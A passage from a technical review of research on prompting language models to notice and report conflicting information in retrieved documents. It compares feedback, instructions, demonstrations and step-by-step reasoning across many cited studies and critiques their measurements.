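| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

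The last two columns cover only the questions on which ConflictScore detected a conflict. Feedback beat the general instruction for all four models, and it corrected at least twice as many answers as it made incorrect. For a question about the biggest university "in the country", the model first chose the University of Phoenix, then identified different definitions in the pages and changed its answer to "it depends on which country you are in".

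Another question was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, but it switched to the wrong answer after seeing that several authoritative-looking pages contradicted this. Pointing out a conflict does not tell the model which answer is right, and a model that follows the majority will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

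It is unclear how much of the improvement came from telling the model about the conflicts. Feedback also gave the model a second attempt, its earlier answer, and new advice to consider the quality and date of each source, while the general instruction gave it only one attempt. A second attempt alone might fix some mistakes, so a fairer comparison would have the model reconsider its answer without telling it about any conflict.

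More importantly for acknowledgement, both prompts asked the model to settle the disagreement, and these figures measure whether it picked the right option. The paper's one worked example with a free-text answer is the one-sided claim about the internet protocol quoted earlier. After feedback, the model rewrote the claim to describe the security advantages that most pages mention and the risk raised by the remaining page. The revised answer acknowledges the conflict well, but one example doesn't show how often feedback would produce such an answer.

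### When the document contradicts the model

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested instructions for cases in which a single text contradicts what the model learned in training. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write short texts about 9,083 subjects from its own knowledge. A program then made an altered copy of each text by replacing a name, date or number with another of the same kind, or by replacing the subject. People checked a sample of the altered texts and found a clear conflict in 96% of them.

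The simplest task was to say whether a text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. When simply asked, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 14% of the altered texts. It raised almost no false alarms, but mainly because it almost never reported a conflict.

Wang and colleagues then broke the task into four steps. First, the model wrote notes on the subject from memory. Second, it split the text into sentences and picked out those it could check against the notes. Third, it compared these sentences with the notes one by one. Finally, it judged the remaining sentences against anything else it could recall. It also had to give reasons at each step after the first. With these instructions, the model found 73% of the altered texts. About 11% of its reports of a conflict were now wrong, which corresponds to false alarms on roughly 9% of the unaltered texts if altered and unaltered texts were equally common.

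A harder task was to locate the conflict. The model received a question about part of the text and had to say whether the text conflicted with its knowledge on that point. The model should ignore an altered date, for example, if the question is about something else. The instructions were to answer from memory first, then look for sentences in the text that answer the question, and compare the two answers. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real, from 0.24 to 0.54. An existing general-purpose method, in which the model asks and answers its own intermediate questions, reached 0.62.

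The task closest to acknowledgement was to give two answers, one based on the text and one based on the model's own knowledge. When simply told to do this, GPT-3.5 Turbo got both right 3% of the time, since it usually gave only one answer. Wang and colleagues raised this to 57% by separating the two parts more clearly, with words such as "solely" and "disregard", and repeating the question before the second answer. Again a general method did nearly as well, with 55% when the model wrote down relevant knowledge before answering. So the large gains came from dividing up the work, and instructions designed for conflicts added little.

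Small changes in wording could matter too. In prompts with demonstrations, asking whether the text was consistent with the model's knowledge, instead of whether it conflicted with it, raised the F1 score for detecting a conflict from 0.53 to 0.73. The same change lowered the score for locating the conflict from 0.54 to 0.14. An operator who tests only one wording could easily draw the wrong conclusion about instructions in general.

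In 2026, Pham Van and Tran returned to the idea of two answers, using a fixed format in which the model states what the text says, what it knows itself, and whether the two conflict. On one kind of misleading text, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported a conflict in 77% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 46%. On clean texts, the rates were 13% and 14%. Some of those apparent false alarms may have been accurate, because a model with a mistaken belief does disagree with a correct text. The format also made the remaining errors less dangerous, because about half of the Qwen model's wrong answers on the misleading texts came with a warning that the sources disagreed.

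Without such a format, current models often fail to mention conflicts. Luo and colleagues gave five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models demonstrably knew. In a multiple-choice test that asked for a short justification but gave no instruction about conflicts, only about a third of responses mentioned the contradiction. In more realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users most need warnings about the most plausible documents, but these also provide the fewest cues for a model instructed to report conflicts. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a prompt would help and describe that as an open question.

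### Instructions in longer and busier prompts

In most of these experiments, the model had little to do besides deal with the conflict. Prompts in commercial systems tend to be longer. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that employees and customers had asked working systems in China, and added about eight requirements to each, on matters such as format, tone and audience. Some prompts also contained rules for handling evidence, such as what to do when documents contradict each other.

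On the 309 cases with conflicting documents, all 13 models recognised conflicts more often when the prompt contained such rules. But across prompts with and without the rules, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised only 44% of conflicts, and GPT-4.1 only 19%. The models date from 2025, and the judge agreed closely with human experts on whether a response recognised the conflict.

The comparison probably overstates what the rules achieve, or at least can't isolate it. Miao and colleagues compared different questions rather than giving a model the same question with and without rules, and rules for evidence were more common in some fields, such as law, than in others, such as web search. Their category of rules also includes requirements to cite sources or report missing information, so some prompts in the "with rules" group may not have mentioned conflicts. If so, this would instead make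 the effect look smaller than it is.

In a related test, they mixed in irrelevant documents, and the best model met 84% of the individual requirements but met all of them at once in only 27% of its answers. This helps explain why a model may drop an instruction to report conflicts when it also has to produce a table in a formal tone, even if the instruction works well by itself.

Long documents cause a different problem, because the model has to decide where to look. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had six models review 31 complete scientific manuscripts. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each manuscript, a human reviewer had documented a mismatch between the text and a figure or table. In one, the caption says that a setup takes text as input, but the diagram shows it taking a photograph.

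When models were asked neutrally for a review, 4.3% of the 186 reviews identified the documented mismatch, as judged by two language models. Adding an instruction to check for contradictions did not clearly help. Naming the flawed figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised the share to 20.4%. When the models first had to choose which figures to check, ranking them by how central they were to the paper, the share was 4.8%, and the flawed figure was among their top three only 34% of the time.

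The graders were lenient. In a separate set of reviews from the same study, two of the researchers confirmed only 10 of 19 accepted diagnoses, so the true rates are probably even lower. But the difference between naming the figure and only asking for a check is large, and is consistent with the results on implicit conflicts in *WikiContradict*. An instruction to report contradictions helps most with those the model would have come across anyway.

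Finally, telling a model how to resolve a conflict can make it report the conflict less often. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents, models that act by calling software tools, on tasks whose written procedure conflicted with a preference the user had stated earlier. A directive on resolving such conflicts made the agents comply more often, but one model that had sometimes told the user about the overridden preference did so less often with the directive, in 11 of 53 runs. Most agents said nothing about the conflict with or without the directive. In 876 of the 887 runs in which a model settled the conflict by calling a tool, it output only the call, with no accompanying text.

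## Showing the model examples: their kind, number and choice

An operator can use a demonstration to show the model the answer they want instead of describing it in an instruction. For example, they could put two passages about a composer's year of birth before the question about the library's opening year, along with the answer "Document A gives 1810, but Document B gives 1813."

A model could learn the format from demonstrations and name the documents in its own answer. It could also learn which answers are allowed, such as giving two years instead of one. Or it could learn the task itself, which is to compare the documents and look for a disagreement. One sentence of instructions can probably explain the format and the allowed answers, so demonstrations are most useful if models also learn the task from them.

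### What models learn from demonstrations

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn a task from the demonstrations in a prompt. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. They gave six models, including GPT-3, 16 demonstrations per prompt and then replaced the right answers in the demonstrations with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, much less than they should have if the models had learned the task from the demonstrations, and mostly stayed well above the scores without demonstrations.

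Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Models did about as badly with demonstrations that contained only inputs or only answers as with no demonstrations. So the demonstrations helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and the format that pairs them. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired the ability to do the tasks in training.

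If the same holds for conflicts, a demonstration mostly shows the model that it may report one. That would fit GPT-4's behaviour on *WikiContradict*, where it found 90% of conflicts when asked to check for them but rarely mentioned them in its answers. But the experiment with random answers covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and there were exceptions to the average results. On one dataset of financial phrases, random answers lowered a model's score by nearly 14 points.

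Models can learn more than this when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to keep track of fruit names arranged in a graph and give the one two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations, and ruling out wrong candidates could not explain the whole gain. Wrong answers also matter more when the demonstrations are the only source of the rule. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) had models infer a rule from demonstrations that contradicted each other. The contradictions lowered accuracy, and switching off some internal components sensitive to them reduced the drop by over 10%.

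On familiar reasoning problems, however, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did at least as well with no examples as with eight. It concluded that the examples mainly helped align the format of the output.

Reporting conflicts probably falls somewhere in between. Any current model can distinguish 1810 from 1813, but it can't determine whether the operator wants "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" to count as a disagreement. An example could show which the operator wants.

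### Examples that cite both documents

In 2024, Shaier and colleagues tested demonstrations on conflicting documents with five open models that are now very old: Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B), MPT-7B and Falcon-7B. Each document had a tag such as "Document 1" so that the model could cite it. The prompts contained 0, 1, 3 or 5 demonstrations, each with conflicting answers attributed to their documents.

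One test used ambiguous questions, each with two answers in separate documents. Another paired each passage with a copy in which the name that answers the question was replaced. In one pair, the original names Woodrow Wilson as the 28th president of the United States, and the copy names Angela Hunte. The table shows how often Llama-2-70B gave both answers, and its citation accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Ambiguous questions: both answers | Ambiguous questions: citations | Near-duplicates: both answers | Near-duplicates: citations |
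|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.4% | 45.6% | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 45.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One demonstration produced nearly all the gain. The last row contains zeros because five demonstrations with long passages exceeded the maximum prompt length, which cut off the question at the end. With five demonstrations, Llama-2-70B gave at least one right answer only 0.1% of the time, compared with 94.1% with three.

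The drop from 35.4% to 30.1% on the ambiguous questions is probably noise. The published percentages for this test are all multiples of 1/93 or 1/186, which suggests that the test has 93 questions and that the drop amounts to five of these. The two smaller Llama models gave both answers slightly more often with five demonstrations than with three.

Smaller models benefited less on the ambiguous questions. With three demonstrations, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 gave both answers about 22% of the time, MPT-7B 9.6% and Falcon-7B 5.3%. The near-duplicates were easier, partly because the two passages differ in only one name. When Shaier and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the altered passages, Llama-2-7B's rate of giving both answers with three demonstrations fell from 76.4% to 56.0%.

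It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from recognising conflicts. The prompt without examples did not include an instruction to cite sources. The prompts with examples added a warning that the texts "may conflict with each other", an instruction to answer like the examples if they did, and the exact wording that the scoring program searched for. A fairer comparison would keep the warning and describe the format, but leave out the examples. Without that comparison, the rise in citation accuracy from 0% to 45.6% mainly shows that the model can copy a format.

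In another of their tests, they showed the models one document at a time, with no warning or demonstrations, and collected the answers. Llama-2-70B then found both answers to 25.8% of the ambiguous questions, against 4.3% when it saw the documents together. It could evidently find many second answers that it didn't report. For Llama-2-7B, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, this method even beat the best prompt with plain demonstrations. So on ambiguous questions, the demonstrations may have helped largely by showing the models that they could give more than one answer.

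On the near-duplicates, showing the model one document at a time worked much less well than demonstrations did, with 45.8% for Llama-2-70B, possibly because the model corrected the altered passage from memory when it saw that passage alone. With both passages and three demonstrations, it answered the question about Wilson by attributing "Woodrow Wilson" to one document and "Angela Hunte" to the other. That counts as a perfect answer, but a user who doesn't know American history would think the two names are equally plausible, because the format leaves no room to say that one is absurd.

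### Questions that need several documents

Shaier and colleagues also tested multi-hop questions, which require combining information from several documents. They used a small language model to replace the key answer with other words, so that each question had three conflicting answers. For example, the documents name Ebola, rabies and Zika as the viral disease for which a Chinese company has developed a vaccine. One version of the test had up to six relevant documents, and the other added irrelevant ones, called distractors, for a total of up to 14.

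This test also included fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. The table shows how often four models gave at least two of the three answers. (Llama-2-70B was too costly to include.)

| Model | No distractors: none / three demonstrations / fine-tuned | With distractors: none / three demonstrations / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.6% / 36.1% / 90.0% | 16.8% / 9.3% / 17.3% |
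| Llama-2-13B | 21.3% / 68.9% / 93.3% | 15.8% / 20.0% / 16.3% |
| MPT-7B | 16.0% / 24.0% / 84.3% | 13.0% / 8.6% / 15.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.6% / 15.4% / 75.3% | 7.5% / 8.0% / 8.4% |

Without distractors, demonstrations helped three of the four models. Llama-2-13B improved a lot, giving all three answers 37.0% of the time, up from 4.6%. With distractors, the benefit mostly disappeared. The paper's text describes demonstrations as improving on the plain prompt here too, but its results show that all four models gave all three answers less often with demonstrations than without. No model's citation accuracy exceeded 1.3%. Demonstrations also lowered the share of questions with at least one right answer, from 59.8% to 38.0% for Llama-2-7B.

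This is probably the most discouraging result in the study, because the version with distractors is closer to real search results. Shaier and colleagues suspect that the number of documents, the complexity of the questions or badly suited examples may explain the result. Longer prompts might also have made it harder for these old models to find the relevant passages.

Fine-tuning looks far better than demonstrations on the version without distractors, but it did not carry over to the version with them. It also beat plain demonstrations on ambiguous questions, where Llama-2-7B gave both answers 35.4% of the time after training and at most 24.7% with demonstrations. On the near-duplicates, three demonstrations did better than training, at 76.4% against 61.0%.

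Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unaltered passages with no conflict far more than demonstrations did. Llama-2-7B answered 84.8% of these questions correctly with the plain prompt, 84.1% with three demonstrations and 64.3% after fine-tuning. MPT-7B fell from 81.2% to 73.9% with demonstrations and to 51.3% after fine-tuning. Falcon-7B improved slightly with demonstrations but fell from 71.1% to 46.3% after fine-tuning. The training data contained only conflicts, so the models had no chance to learn when a single answer is enough.

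The small losses with demonstrations don't show that false alarms were rare, because string matching doesn't penalise a made-up second answer.

### Examples with and without a conflict

In *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem. With or without demonstrations, their prompt told the model to answer "conflict" if the documents gave different answers, so any gain from the demonstrations was beyond what the instruction achieved alone.

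The questions came from two datasets, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, and each came with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. To create a conflict, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a passage supporting a wrong answer, which was inserted at a random place among the five. Each model answered every question twice, once with the extra passage and once without.

Park and colleagues used two kinds of demonstration. An ordinary demonstration had a question, a short passage and the answer. A conflict demonstration added a second passage that supported a different answer, and the desired response was "conflict". They kept the total number of demonstrations constant when comparing the two kinds, so that a longer prompt could not explain the difference. The table gives the share of conflicts that each model reported on Natural Questions.

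| Demonstrations | Llama-3-70B | Qwen1.5-72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.8% | 28.7% |
| 1 ordinary | 16.2% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| 3 ordinary | 15.3% | 19.8% | 29.2% |
| 2 ordinary, 1 conflict | 25.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| 5 ordinary | 24.4% | 16.6% | 23.7% |
| 3 ordinary, 2 conflict | 35.2% | 24.2% | 31.6% |

For Llama-3-70B, replacing one or two ordinary demonstrations with conflict demonstrations raised detection by 10 or 11 points. The effect was larger on WebQuestions, where detection rose from 13.0% with five ordinary demonstrations to 35.4% with three ordinary and two conflict demonstrations. Judging by the percentages, one dataset has about 890 questions and the other about 540, so these gains are well beyond noise. Even in the best result, the model missed almost two in three conflicts, despite an instruction and two examples of what to do.

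Qwen1.5-72B also gained from conflict demonstrations, but it did slightly better with three demonstrations in total than with five. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved, with its detection rate rising from 28.7% without demonstrations to 31.6% with the best mixture. On WebQuestions, it did better with three ordinary demonstrations (42.5%) than with any mixture.

Ordinary demonstrations helped even though none of them contained a conflict. Format is again a likely explanation. The program kept only the first ten tokens of each response (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so a model that began with a long introduction could lose credit for a correct answer. Demonstrations with short answers would discourage such introductions. Consistent with this, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions without a conflict rose from 58.5% to 72.8% with five ordinary demonstrations. But Qwen1.5-72B found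 more conflicts while its accuracy on the other questions fell slightly, so format can't be the whole explanation.

There are two reasons to be careful about the gain from conflict demonstrations. First, in both the demonstrations and the test, a language model created the conflicts by writing a passage around a swapped name. The two sets of passages came from different models, but a model under test might still learn to spot this kind of passage without getting better at noticing that two real web pages disagree. Second, the conflict demonstrations always came last, right before the question, so their position may explain part of the gain.

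#### False alarms

Park and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate (on questions without an inserted passage) for only two prompts, the one without demonstrations and the one with three ordinary demonstrations.

| Model | Natural Questions: none → 3 ordinary | WebQuestions: none → 3 ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.2% → 1.3% | 1.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 3.9% → 8.4% | 7.3% → 12.9% |
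| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.1% → 20.8% | 25.3% → 30.2% |

Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse at recognizing conflicts than its detection rate suggests. It answered "conflict" for 28.7% of the Natural Questions with an inserted conflict and for 17.1% of the same questions without one, a difference of under 12 percentage points. With three ordinary demonstrations, the difference shrank to about 8 points because false alarms increased more than detections did. Llama-3-70B started with a lower detection rate, but with demonstrations it detected more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms.

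Some of the responses counted as false alarms may have been correct, because five Wikipedia passages can disagree even when no one has introduced a conflict, or can answer different readings of an ambiguous question. The study did not check for this.

The false-alarm rate with conflict demonstrations, the figure an operator would most want, is missing. Accuracy on questions without an inserted conflict is indirect evidence. Replacing two of five ordinary demonstrations with conflict demonstrations lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 72.8% to 71.0%, and raised it slightly on WebQuestions. The largest loss for any model was 3.5 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on WebQuestions. So the conflict demonstrations probably didn't turn many correct answers into false alarms, though they could have turned wrong answers into false alarms without affecting accuracy.

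### Better detection or just more warnings

When demonstrations raise the detection rate, the model may have become better at telling conflicts from agreement, or just readier to report them.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-3.5 Turbo handles texts that contradict what it learned in training. They used four demonstrations, balanced between conflicts and non-conflicts and drawn from different subjects. When the model only had to detect whether a text conflicted with its knowledge, the demonstrations raised the share of conflicts found from 14% to 35%, still with almost no false alarms.

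When the model had to say whether the conflict concerned a particular question, the share of conflicts it found rose from 15% to 86%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 62% to 40%. If the test paired every text with every question, as the description suggests, a quarter of the cases were real conflicts. On that assumption, the false-alarm rate would have risen from about 3% to 44%, and the model would have reported a conflict in more than half of all cases. The F1 score still more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.54, so that score alone doesn't show the increase in false reports.

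Their demonstrations helped most when the model had to give one answer from the text and one from its own knowledge. Two demonstrations raised the share of responses with both answers right from 3% to 29% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 6% to 60% for GPT-4. Again, the models seem to have learned the format, in this case that the response should contain two answers. The larger gain for GPT-4 suggests that a more capable model improves more once it has learned what kind of answer to give.

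Classification tasks unrelated to conflicts show a similar shift. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models judge whether responses were in line with human rights and compared their answers with human judgments. Adding two acceptable and two unacceptable examples mainly changed how strict the models were. Fanar, which had been too lenient, caught many more violations with the examples. Grok became slightly more lenient. By the paper's published counts, it caught 76.5% of violations, down from 79.1%, and wrongly flagged 6.0% of acceptable responses, down from 6.8%.

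*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models can recognise phrases in which the verb carries little meaning, such as "take a walk". Without examples, the models tended to answer "no" every time. Adding positive and negative examples largely corrected this, and two of the three models reached about 84% to 86% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B overcorrected and answered "yes" for many ordinary phrases.

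Models can also copy the pattern of an example too closely. In *CLEV* (2025), showing a language model three examples improved its performance as a judge of answers by about 2%. But on multi-step questions, the model kept following the structure of the examples even when a question called for different reasoning.

If every demonstration contains a conflict, as in the experiments of Shaier and colleagues, a model could conclude that the right answer always mentions two documents. It seems safer to include some examples where the documents agree and the answer is plain, especially near misses such as two dates that differ only in detail. Neither Shaier and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested near misses. The ordinary demonstrations of Park and colleagues contained a single passage, so none showed two documents that agree.

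### How many, how similar and in what order

Researchers have tested the kind and number of demonstrations directly on conflicts. For similarity and order, the evidence comes from other tasks.

The results for conflicts agree fairly well that one or two demonstrations give most of the benefit. Llama-2-70B got most of its gain from one. Wang and colleagues found that scores generally levelled off at about two, although more helped when the model had to give two separate answers. Smaller models may need a few more. On the near-duplicates, Llama-2-7B gave both answers 64.0% of the time with one demonstration and 76.4% with three, and its citation accuracy rose from 51.6% to 77.6%.

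Other tasks mostly show the same pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025), models had to identify a company report's attitude towards debt, earnings or sales. One example brought the largest improvement, and five or ten added little. Min and colleagues saw little further gain beyond eight examples. The graph-tracking task is an exception. GPT-6.1-Terra needed many more examples for it, presumably because the models had to learn the task from scratch.

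Demonstrations of conflicts are also longer than most, because each needs at least two documents. The prompt that overflowed the context window in 2024 would fit easily into a current model's, but a long prompt still costs more and puts more text between the instruction and the question.

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that calls the choice of examples the most critical factor, which is the common view. One popular method is picking examples that resemble the user's question. Park and colleagues did this by masking the names in each question and comparing what was left, so a question about who played a part in one film would match similar questions about other films.

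They compared this method with random selection only on questions whose answer might be missing from the documents, and only with ordinary demonstrations. Similar examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points and Llama-3-70B's by 1 to 3 points. One of these comparisons is doubtful, because the paper gives Llama-3-70B's accuracy with five similar examples as 59.1% in one place and 57.2% in another. Its accuracy with random examples was 57.9%, so if the lower figure is correct, similar examples did slightly worse.

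The gain also came almost entirely from questions that the documents answered. When the answer was missing, random examples were sometimes better. With three demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 70.0% of these cases with random examples and 67.3% with similar ones. Similar examples therefore helped the model answer questions, but didn't clearly help it recognise that something was wrong with the documents, so we can't safely assume that they help with conflicts. The example and the question may need to share the same kind of disagreement, such as an outdated figure or an incorrect subtraction, which the wording of a question rarely shows.

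The order of the examples has greatly affected the accuracy of older models. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four example film reviews, which were a mix of positive and negative. With some orders, models classified over 85% of reviews correctly, while with others they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A good order for one model could be useless for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version.

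Most bad orders of the examples failed because the model gave nearly the same answer to every input. A model asked to report conflicts would then do so almost always or almost never, depending only on which example comes first or last. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, was already much less sensitive to order on film reviews, but its results still varied a lot on a test of whether sentences are subjective.

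In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in more recent models. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Changing the order produced a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, which would typically put the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart. Changing the examples produced a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The similarity of the two effects casts some doubt on the idea that choosing examples matters far more than ordering them. But the experiment used randomly drawn examples, so it doesn't show how much careful selection could achieve.

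An operator can look for a good order for the examples by testing several on questions with known answers. Li and colleagues found that about 250 such questions were enough, and that for classification, trying 16 to 32 orders found one within 2% of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one dataset was no better than average on another. They did not test retrieval-augmented generation, and they measured only accuracy, so the effect of order on false alarms is unknown.

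The documents inside the prompt also have an order, and in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, models relied more on the early ones. When the documents were about different people or places with the same name, the first one accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. Demonstrations that give every document equal space might counteract this, but the study instead adjusted the model's internal activity directly.

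### Demonstrations for newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 follow instructions about format far better than Llama-2 did, so they should gain less from seeing the format demonstrated. Demonstrations can even make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave such models worked solutions to related problems before difficult math and science questions. Every model's accuracy fell, and it fell further with more examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning by changing the rules of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every problem without demonstrations and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. Most of the other models also did worse with demonstrations.

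Neither result transfers directly to conflicts. The harmful examples in *From Harm to Help* contained long chains of reasoning, whereas a conflict demonstration can consist of two short passages and a one-sentence answer. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), however, found that demonstrations can help. It tested whether models could detect manipulated financial texts without seeing the originals. Larger models and reasoning models tended to improve with demonstrations, while smaller ones got worse. GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 45.2% to 57.5% with eight examples.

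The same study found that models did far better when they could compare two versions of a text than with any number of demonstrations. A model given conflicting documents can already make that kind of comparison, though it may not do so.

Some of the newer experiments on conflicts seem to have left out demonstrations. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for writing reports from web pages, but the prompts contained only instructions, so the results don't show whether one good example would have lowered the share of conflicted claims. The positive results for demonstrations come from 2023 and 2024, and from models that often needed to see the format. With a current model, it makes sense to start with a clear instruction and add two or three demonstrations for cases where the operator's wishes aren't obvious, such as dates of different precision. The only way to tell whether the demonstrations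 help is to test the prompt on documents that agree as well as documents that don't.

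## Asking the model to reason step by step about contradictory sources

A model has to compare two documents to notice that they disagree, and it may not do so if it answers immediately. Having it write out its reasoning first might help.

An operator can get a model to write such steps in several ways. A bare request, such as "Let's think step by step," leaves the steps to the model. It doesn't mention conflicts, so the model could reason carefully about the library's opening year using only Document A. The operator can also give the model a demonstration to imitate, with reasoning between the documents and the answer. A prompt can prescribe the steps, for example by telling the model to work out why the documents disagree before it answers. The operator can also choose a reasoning model, which doesn't need to be prompted to reason step by step.

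### "Let's think step by step"

In their 2024 tests of older open models, Shaier and colleagues included a prompt that simply asked the model to reason step by step. The model received the question and the documents, followed by "Let's think step by step", and wrote its reasoning. A second prompt repeated all of this and added "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete.

They also wrote demonstrations with reasoning, which stated that two documents mentioned different answers and then gave both answers with their sources. The table shows how often each model gave both answers to the ambiguous questions.

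| Model | No request or demonstrations | Bare request | Three plain demonstrations | Three demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2% | 1.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 35.4% | 31.1% |
| MPT-7B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% |

Simply asking the model to reason step by step barely changed these figures, and it made some answers worse. Llama-2-70B gave at least one right answer to 54.8% of the questions without the request and 38.7% with it. On the near-duplicate passages, it gave both answers 16.4% of the time without the request and 16.8% with it.

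Shaier and colleagues take this as a sign that models' own reasoning is not enough to handle conflicting facts. That may be true of these models, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The phrase "Therefore, the answer is" implies a single answer, so a model whose reasoning had found both answers might still have given only one. The reasoning prompt also didn't warn that the texts might conflict, while the prompt with plain demonstrations did. To isolate the effect of reasoning, both prompts would need the same warning and an ending that allows two answers.

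Their other explanation is more convincing. They attribute every model's 0% citation accuracy with the bare request to the lack of any instruction to cite. The scoring program checked for a fixed phrase that the models had never been given, so reasoning could have produced it only by luck.

With three demonstrations, all five models did worse when the demonstrations included reasoning. For Llama-2-70B the gap is about four questions, which could be noise, but it also did worse on the near-duplicates, with 83.6% with reasoning and 88.3% without. There were a few exceptions. On multi-hop questions with distractors, for example, Llama-2-7B gave at least two answers 12.6% of the time with reasoning in the demonstrations and 9.3% without it, but 16.8% with no demonstrations.

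The answers in these demonstrations repeat all of the reasoning in slightly different words, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when examples make the same point twice, not that reasoning itself made the results worse. The two prompts also differ in their instructions. Judging by the published wording, only the plain demonstrations came with the warning about conflicts and an instruction to follow the examples.

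The scoring may also have exaggerated the harm. With one demonstration that included reasoning, Llama-2-7B gave both answers for 51.4% of the near-duplicates, but its citation accuracy was only 14.4%. With a plain demonstration, the figures were 64.0% and 51.6%. Citation accuracy may have been low because the model often copied the wording of the reasoning. "Document 1 mentions that the answer is Woodrow Wilson" identifies the source, but it lacks the phrase "According to Document 1" that the scoring program required.

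### Deciding why the sources disagree

If a model doesn't compare the documents on its own, the prompt can specify what to compare. In 2023, Wang and colleagues did this with four-step instructions for texts that contradict a model's training, and the instructions worked much better than a simple question. Cattan and colleagues tried something similar in 2025 for search results that contradict each other. They had models classify each query into one of the five categories described earlier, since the category determines the best response.

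They compared four prompts on all 458 queries:

- The plain prompt asked for a concise, high-quality answer based only on the search results, with a citation for each sentence.
- In the two-step version, the model first chose a category from a list of definitions and examples, with a brief explanation. A second prompt then repeated the plain instructions and added a description of the chosen category.
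- In the combined version, the model chose the category, explained its choice and answered, all in one response.
- For comparison, a fourth prompt supplied the category that the human annotators had chosen.

The table shows the share of responses that handled the disagreement, or the lack of one, as expected. A language model judged the responses.

| Model | Plain | Two-step | Combined | True category supplied |
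|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning mode | 68.3% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 89.3% |

Cattan and colleagues report average gains over the plain prompt of 9 points for the two-step version, 5.5 for the combined version and 24 when the prompt gave the true category. The scores in their table imply a gain of 6.8 rather than 5.5 for the combined version, largely because of Gemma's big improvement. The models handled disagreements better, while the share of responses containing the right answer changed little.

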